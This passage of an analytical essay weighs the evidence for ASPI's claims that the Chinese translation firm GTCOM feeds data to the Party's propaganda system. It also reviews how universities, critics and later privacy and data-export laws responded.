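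If this paraphrase is accurate, GTCOM has said that it receives data through other companies' products, and Hoffman's 2019 guess was right in general. Her evidence would then be considerably stronger, but it still wouldn't show whether GTCOM receives the text of a letter that someone types into iCIBA. "Datasets" could mean the full text of every request, or usage statistics and readings from devices. The introduction doesn't name Alibaba or Kingsoft as a source, and it isn't clear whether the reference to propaganda comes from GTCOM or from ASPI's researchers.

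An outsider could test part of this by watching the network traffic from a phone while someone uses the translator. If the app contacted a server that GTCOM runs, that would be strong evidence. If it contacted only Kingsoft's server, the test would be inconclusive, because Kingsoft could pass the text on from there without leaving a trace on the phone. Settling the question would then require the contract or an engineer who had worked on the connection.

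The arrangement may also vary by customer. STM describes GTCOM's current platforms as running on public and private networks, and a bank or ministry with its own closed network could keep its text from reaching GTCOM.

Haiyun Data is the most troubling partner on the list. It makes software that displays data as maps and charts, and its customers include police in Xinjiang. Zheng reports Hoffman's finding that GTCOM had a cooperation agreement with Haiyun. Slator mentions Haiyun among the partners that help GTCOM collect as much data as possible, but a company that displays data is more likely to buy data from GTCOM than to supply it. The agreement shows that GTCOM was willing to work with a supplier to the police in Xinjiang. It doesn't show that GTCOM's data reached those police, because we would need to know what the two companies built together.

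The evidence on social credit is weaker. "Social credit" is a loose name for Chinese schemes that record whether people and companies pay their debts and obey regulations. Hoffman writes in Open Forum that GTCOM's products "can be applied" to parts of the system. Later in the article, she lists products for judging creditworthiness, linked to social credit, among the tools the company provides to the party-state. But banks everywhere buy software to judge whether borrowers will repay. A link to social credit would matter more if GTCOM's foreign data affected how Chinese officials treated someone, and Hoffman gives no such case.

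GTCOM also obtains language data by openly asking for it. In 2017 it helped to organise the annual meeting of the Language Big Data Alliance, a network of universities, companies and government offices. Jiangsu University, whose School of Foreign Languages joined that year, described the alliance as a platform for sharing resources, including a "billion-size" corpus, a large collection of text used to study language or train translation software. Such material is valuable for translation, but an intelligence officer would learn very little from most of it.

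An agreement from June 2025 fits Hoffman's argument well. GTCOM and the Malaysian Institute of Translation & Books agreed to build a national AI translation platform for Malaysia. GTCOM will supply technology based on large language models, and the institute will contribute its research and data on Malay. They also plan a national corpus and a Chinese–Malay translation system. Malaysia's deputy education minister and the chairman of China Publishing Group attended the signing.

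Here a foreign public body has chosen to share language data with a company in the Party's propaganda system because it wants the service. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the project would support a "China-Malaysia national discourse system", which suggests an unspecified political purpose. But Malaysia's government, unlike an iCIBA user who has never heard of GTCOM, knows who it is dealing with and can set conditions on the data.

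### From translation patents to "deep fakes"

In 2021 Hoffman discussed the clumsy Twitter campaign of 2020 and looked for signs that Chinese influence operations would become more sophisticated. One sign, she wrote, was that GTCOM had "reportedly applied for patents" on machine translation with generative adversarial networks (GANs). She added that GANs can also create images and are the type of technology people associate with "deep fakes", or realistic fake pictures, video and sound. She gave no reference for the patent applications.

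A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces something artificial, such as a picture of a face, and the discriminator classifies pictures as generated or real. Each time the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce better fakes for them to be classified as real. After enough rounds, people may also be unable to tell the fakes from real photographs.

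In translation, the generator is the translation model. Suppose that x is a sentence in Chinese, y is a human's English translation and G(x) is the machine's. The discriminator, D, looks at the Chinese sentence with one of the translations and gives a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that a human wrote the English. Training adjusts D to increase

log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(x, G(x))),

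which rewards it for scoring the human's work high and the machine's work low. Training also adjusts G to increase D(x, G(x)), so that the machine's sentences become harder to distinguish from a human's.

The two uses have little in common beyond this contest. An image generator trains on photographs and produces pixels, while a translation model trains on pairs of sentences and produces words. They also learn from the discriminator differently. Because a pixel can become very slightly darker, the discriminator's corrections can pass smoothly back through the picture to the generator. A translation model has to choose between distinct words, so developers usually treat the discriminator's score as a reward and let the model learn by trial and error.

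A company that had patented such a translation method would need different data, a different model and much more work to produce a fake video of a politician. Its engineers would understand the general idea, but so would thousands of other people, because researchers published it in 2014. A patent application also doesn't show that the company uses the method, since companies apply for many patents on things they never sell.

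Hoffman could have made a better argument about text. Adversarial training aims to make machine-written sentences sound human, and fluent foreign-language text is useful to a propaganda office even without video. General-purpose language models have since made GANs unnecessary for that, and GTCOM has moved in the same direction. CIIE's *Translation Service* (2019), a company profile updated since that date, credits it with a large multilingual model called GeWu. *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25* (Zong, Bei and colleagues, 2025) compares specialised translation models with large language models across five language pairs. The comparison was for an open research competition, as one would expect from a company that sells translation.

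### What the data is for

Hoffman's claim about what GTCOM's data is for depends mostly on who owns the company. In her 2021 paper, she wrote that the Propaganda Department's supervision "suggests an intent" to develop tools for manipulating opinion abroad, such as social media comments, images and videos made with AI. That is a reasonable suspicion given who owns the company, but Liang had spoken about security risks and intelligence, and the patents concerned translation. Hoffman also wrote in the same paper that it was "not immediately clear" what GTCOM's data would eventually be used for.

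## How universities, critics, researchers and governments responded

Most people who heard of GTCOM in October 2019 did so through the press, which stated some of Hoffman's claims more strongly than she had. In Open Forum, she wrote that the amount of data GTCOM said one of its media platforms collected was equivalent to five trillion words a day. Li and Wen wrote that the company "can mine" this amount for China's national-security apparatus, presenting a sales claim as a proven capability and adding a user for the data. Slator presented the figure as Hoffman's own estimate of what the whole company handled, so its readers could easily have thought she had measured GTCOM's traffic.

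Descriptions of GTCOM's relationships also changed. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle covered the report in its Chinese edition on 16 October. *DW Chinese*, Chinascope's English summary of that story, says GTCOM "belongs to" the Propaganda Department and shares its data with Haiyun Data, the supplier to police in Xinjiang. Zheng had reported only a cooperation agreement between the two companies. The full South China Morning Post story also disclosed that the newspaper is owned by Alibaba, whose cloud business Hoffman names as a GTCOM partner.

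GTCOM did not respond when Li and Wen asked for comment, and none of these stories includes a reply from the company or a comment about it from the Chinese government. Its silence isn't an admission. GTCOM is based in Beijing and sells mainly to Chinese customers, so it may have seen no point in arguing with a think tank in Canberra. But it could have briefly said whether it keeps the text that people translate.

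### The universities

Hoffman counted Western universities among the partners that help the Party collect data, and Li and Wen mentioned GTCOM agreements with universities in Sydney, Vienna and elsewhere. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) denied any relationship with GTCOM or with the Language Big Data Alliance, the network whose 2017 meeting GTCOM helped to organise (UTS 2019). UTS published the denial on 9 October, five days before Hoffman's report came out, in its answers to questions from *Four Corners*, an investigative programme on the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC).

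UTS did acknowledge working with Haiyun Data. A Chinese website had reported that the two had set up a joint AI laboratory, but UTS called this "a complete misrepresentation". It said their only collaboration was a project, begun in 2018, on digitising Chinese notes that several people had handwritten on printed documents. Handwriting is harder for software to read than print because people form characters differently. UTS said offices around the world could use the research.

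The statement addresses the claim about the laboratory but not Hoffman's broader argument, which concerns technology that is useful in any office. Such technology could also be useful to police, who keep paper files with notes in the margins. Nothing in the statement suggests that Haiyun used the research for policing, but to rule that out, UTS would have had to publish the terms of the project, including who owned the software and what Haiyun could do with it.

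In an earlier and more serious case, UTS reviewed its partnership with China Electronics Technology Corporation, a state-owned defence group, after reports that one of the group's subsidiaries had developed surveillance technology for Xinjiang. The review found that the research needed further development before it could be applied, and that the dates ruled out direct use in Xinjiang. UTS nonetheless had no plans for further work with the group.

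The reported link with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) is harder to assess. Chinascope names UNSW as one of many universities that work with GTCOM, but does not describe the work. UNSW was worried about Chinese influence at the time. Bavas and Duffy (2020), in *University of New South Wales refuses to release internal investigation*, reported that the university had commissioned an internal review, which went to its board in August 2019, two months before Hoffman's report. UNSW would not release the review, and a freedom of information request gave the ABC only basic details, so outsiders can't tell from it what UNSW knew about GTCOM or whether it had looked at the company.

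Times Higher Education's *Australian v-cs 'in a coma' over China collaboration risks* (2019) recorded the universities' general defence. Catriona Jackson, chief executive of the industry body Universities Australia, said the outcome of a collaboration was very hard to predict and universities were diligent about obeying the law. Clive Hamilton, an ethicist at Charles Sturt University and a prominent critic of China, said universities had been "in a coma". Hoffman could accept both of Jackson's points, because obeying the law is limited reassurance if nobody can predict where research will lead, and Hoffman thought the law was too weak anyway.

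The Australian Government was already acting on research security, having promised a taskforce on foreign interference in universities in August 2019. A parliamentary committee then held a wider inquiry from October 2020 to March 2022 and made 27 recommendations, according to the government's formal response (Australian Government, 2023). These measures addressed what universities share with foreign partners, but a student can translate a letter with GTCOM's software without any agreement between her university and the company.

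### Criticism of the evidence, the funding and the tone

On the evening that ASPI released the report, the ABC broadcast "Red Flags", the *Four Corners* programme about Chinese influence in Australian universities. A preview in TV Tonight (2019) quoted a cyber security researcher on "tech enhanced authoritarianism", Hoffman's phrase. It also quoted a Chinese scholar who said the focus on China was "like a witch hunt", in which "Red Peril" had replaced the "Yellow Peril" of older anti-Chinese prejudice.

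The World Socialist Web Site made the same charge more harshly. Its article *Australia* (2019) called the programme "an exercise in state propaganda" meant to stir up hostility to China. It objected that the programme treated Chinese students' political activity as sinister, and that the programme's section on research was mostly a list of projects. It added that the American and Australian militaries also fund research on Australian campuses.

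The article does not mention GTCOM or Hoffman's report. Its complaint about lists of projects does apply to the weaker parts of her case, such as partnerships whose contents nobody has described. The comparison with military research is a reasonable charge of double standards, but it has no bearing on whether GTCOM's data reaches the Party. Fran Martin, who studies Chinese students' experiences at the University of Melbourne, made a narrower criticism. She told Times Higher Education that the ABC's revelations about a student association's embassy links were not new and seemed "rather overblown". She too was criticising the broadcasts and did not address the evidence on GTCOM.

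Thorne's 2020 paper comes closer to testing Hoffman's argument, but it examined a different company, TRS, in detail, and GTCOM might be better or worse at interpreting foreign data.

Other critics focus on who funds ASPI. Slator notes that Australia's Department of Defence partly funds the institute, and Li and Wen add that Western defence contractors do too. The US State Department paid for the follow-up study. *Singing from the Songsheet*, an article on the Australian public-policy site Pearls and Irritations, concerns another ASPI report. It suggested renaming the institute the "American Strategic Policy Institute" and accused it of deleting an acknowledgement that the State Department had funded that report. *Foreign influencers accusation just won't stand up*, an opinion piece on the Chinese news site Shine, also concerns a different report. It accuses ASPI of promoting claims about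 forced labour to get products from Xinjiang banned.

In response to questions about its funding, ASPI (2024) says that it names its funders in its annual report and in individual publications, and that it makes its own editorial decisions. Readers can check only the first claim. An official review, *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese 2024), looked more broadly at what Australian agencies pay outside organisations for work on national security.

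A defence ministry has an interest in research that finds threats, and its funding may well influence which companies a think tank studies and how it describes them. But the funding isn't a reason to dismiss the whole report, because GTCOM itself published some of the evidence, including what Liang Haoyu said in 2017. The funding matters more where readers have to trust ASPI's judgement, for example in its choice of the word "controlled" or its paraphrases of Chinese documents. Sceptical readers can check these against the original Chinese.

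### From one company to a network

ASPI published the follow-up study, *Truth and Reality with Chinese Characteristics*, in May 2024. Hoffman, Hoja and colleagues (2024) took GTCOM as their starting point and spent months tracing connections from the Central Propaganda Department through companies and their subsidiaries to shareholders and partners. They drew the results as network diagrams and chose case studies from the kinds of business that kept appearing.

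They included both state-owned companies and those on the official list of "national key cultural export" enterprises, which the Propaganda Department compiles with the ministries of commerce, finance and culture, according to *About the project*. Private companies on the list receive tax incentives and other benefits that state-owned cultural companies enjoy. Using the list added dozens of mobile game makers.

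The wider search includes weaker connections. A games company that receives a tax break has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but the tax break does not give anyone access to its players' data. A line on a network diagram can represent either state ownership or a tax break, so the number of lines is a poor measure of the Department's power.

The clearest finding on data access concerns the People's Public Opinion Cloud, a monitoring platform for government and corporate customers. Citing the platform's own web page, Hoffman and colleagues report that it combines about half a million information sources from 182 countries in 42 languages and offers public-security agencies tools for following sentiment about sensitive events. As with GTCOM's media platform, the figures show how much the system monitors but not what anyone does with the results.

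The evidence on consumer apps is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues write that the shopping app Temu collects large amounts of data that is "likely to be shared" with the propaganda system, and that the video game *Genshin Impact* creates similar risks. The Watch, a US military magazine, quotes Hoffman as saying that Temu's data could show what particular groups of people like and dislike. That use is plausible, but she doesn't cite a case in which propagandists obtained the data. According to the magazine, Chinese authorities had not yet responded to the study.

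Press coverage again went further than the research. The Taipei Times (2024) wrote that the study revealed how the Party uses propaganda "to brainwash people in other countries". Hoffman and colleagues had described the Party's attempts to shape narratives and perceptions. They would have needed evidence about the audience to show that those attempts had brainwashed anyone.

The study's summary and website repeat the 2019 report's claims about GTCOM. This matters most for the statement that GTCOM claims "downstream access" to data from products it supplies to other companies. Hoffman and colleagues cite only *Engineering Global Consent* for that statement, so it is neither a later discovery nor independent confirmation.

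The statement is also hard to reconcile with the cautious guess Hoffman made about embedded translation in 2019, as Slator reported it, because she probably would not have needed to guess if the company had openly claimed such access. The two could both be accurate if GTCOM was claiming access to data from certain devices and programs, while Hoffman was guessing about translated text.

Later researchers relied less on how companies describe themselves. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) examines censorship and surveillance using tests of large language models, procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements. Leaks have given outsiders an even closer view. Besides the GoLaxy documents, researchers obtained files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes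 how Geedge's system combines a citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile. Similar internal documents from GTCOM would settle most of the arguments about the company.

### The recommendations and later law

In 2019, Hoffman recommended that governments strengthen privacy laws and schemes that make foreign influence transparent, spend more on data literacy and data transparency, and take a new approach to foreign propaganda. Laws in Australia and the United States now cover some of these areas, though there is no sign that her report caused them.

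Privacy law has changed the most. Recorded Future judged in 2022 that such laws were likely to hinder the Party's efforts to tailor propaganda to particular audiences. Australia raised the maximum penalties for serious privacy breaches that year, and in 2024 it gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. Under its Privacy Act, a company that sends personal information abroad must generally take reasonable steps to ensure the recipient handles it properly, and may be liable if the recipient doesn't. This partly answers Hoffman's objection that democratic regulators can't police a company in Beijing, because Australian regulators can penalise the Australian company that sent the data there.

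A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts commercial deals that would give China and five other "countries of concern", or companies tied to them, access to large quantities of Americans' sensitive data. GTCOM would count as a company tied to China because it is state-owned and based in Beijing.

Hoffman worried about downstream access to data, such as GTCOM would gain if an American software firm used it to translate patients' records. Before giving GTCOM access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans within a year, the firm would have to meet federal security requirements meant to keep GTCOM from seeing identifiable data in readable form. Because GTCOM would need to read the records to translate them, the requirements would rule out the deal for most purposes.

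The rule has much less effect on GTCOM's other sources. It concerns deals between organisations, so it generally doesn't stop an American from typing a letter into a Chinese company's app. It also excludes material already widely available to the public, which would cover most of the news and posts that GTCOM collects. A single business contract with five names and telephone numbers would be far below the rule's threshold, and contact details linked only to other contact details don't count as sensitive.

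Campus Morning Mail's *Checking on the safety of campus secrets* notes that Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme dates from 2018, the year before Hoffman's report, and that Parliament later reviewed it. The scheme requires people to register if they try to influence Australian politics on behalf of a foreign government or a related organisation. Selling translation software is not that kind of influence, so Hoffman and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments could require any technology company with direct links to China's propaganda system to register. They noted that the United States had already used its own foreign influence law to make the Chinese state media companies Xinhua and CGTN register. Registration would let GTCOM's customers see who owns it, but it wouldn't limit what the company collects. The Justice Department's rule creates no public register of this kind.

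Australian companies must say in their privacy policies whether they are likely to send personal information abroad and, where practical, to which countries. A reader might learn that her data goes to China, but the policy need not mention GTCOM. The American rule requires some companies to keep records for the government, which does little to inform that reader. Hoffman and colleagues recommend closer checks on digital supply chains and cite the software "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. The list would help if the program contained GTCOM's code, but it could miss a translation service that runs on GTCOM's own server.

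The Justice Department's rule doesn't address data literacy, which depends more on teaching than on law. Training could persuade people not to paste confidential contracts into free translation websites, whoever owns them, but they wouldn't learn from it what a particular operator does with the text.

Governments have made the least progress on propaganda. The Australian Government proposed giving its media regulator more power over how online platforms handle misinformation, but abandoned the bill in November 2024 because it lacked Senate support. The American rule may deprive propagandists of some data, but it doesn't regulate their messages. Hoffman advised governments to recognise that foreign actors may have different interests and values. She went further in the South China Morning Post, saying that choosing Chinese technology "increasingly means acceptance of the party-state's values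 system". That claim is hard to reconcile with her argument that people use these services because they are convenient, often without knowing who supplies them.
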